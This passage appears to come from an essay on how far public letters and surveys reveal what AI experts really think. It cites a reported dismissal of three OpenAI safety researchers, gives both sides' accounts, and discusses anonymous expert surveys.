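Letters and surveys are informative only if experts can say what they think. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

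The public facts don't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, and Balesni's work involved sharing material with other companies, though the three researchers say he removed sensitive details first. They also wrote that they feared the way people talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke may decide to say less.

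If so, public statements will become less informative about some subjects than others. An employee can safely sign a general warning that the chief scientist has also signed. Saying that the company's own tests are inadequate is riskier, and outsiders have few other ways to learn about that. Anonymous surveys offer some protection. In a late 2025 study described by MIT Sloan, AI experts assessed risks over three rounds, and the researchers collected every answer anonymously and published only combined results. Anonymity prevents readers from checking any one expert's interests, but a survey can still report separate totals for people who work at AI companies and people who don't.
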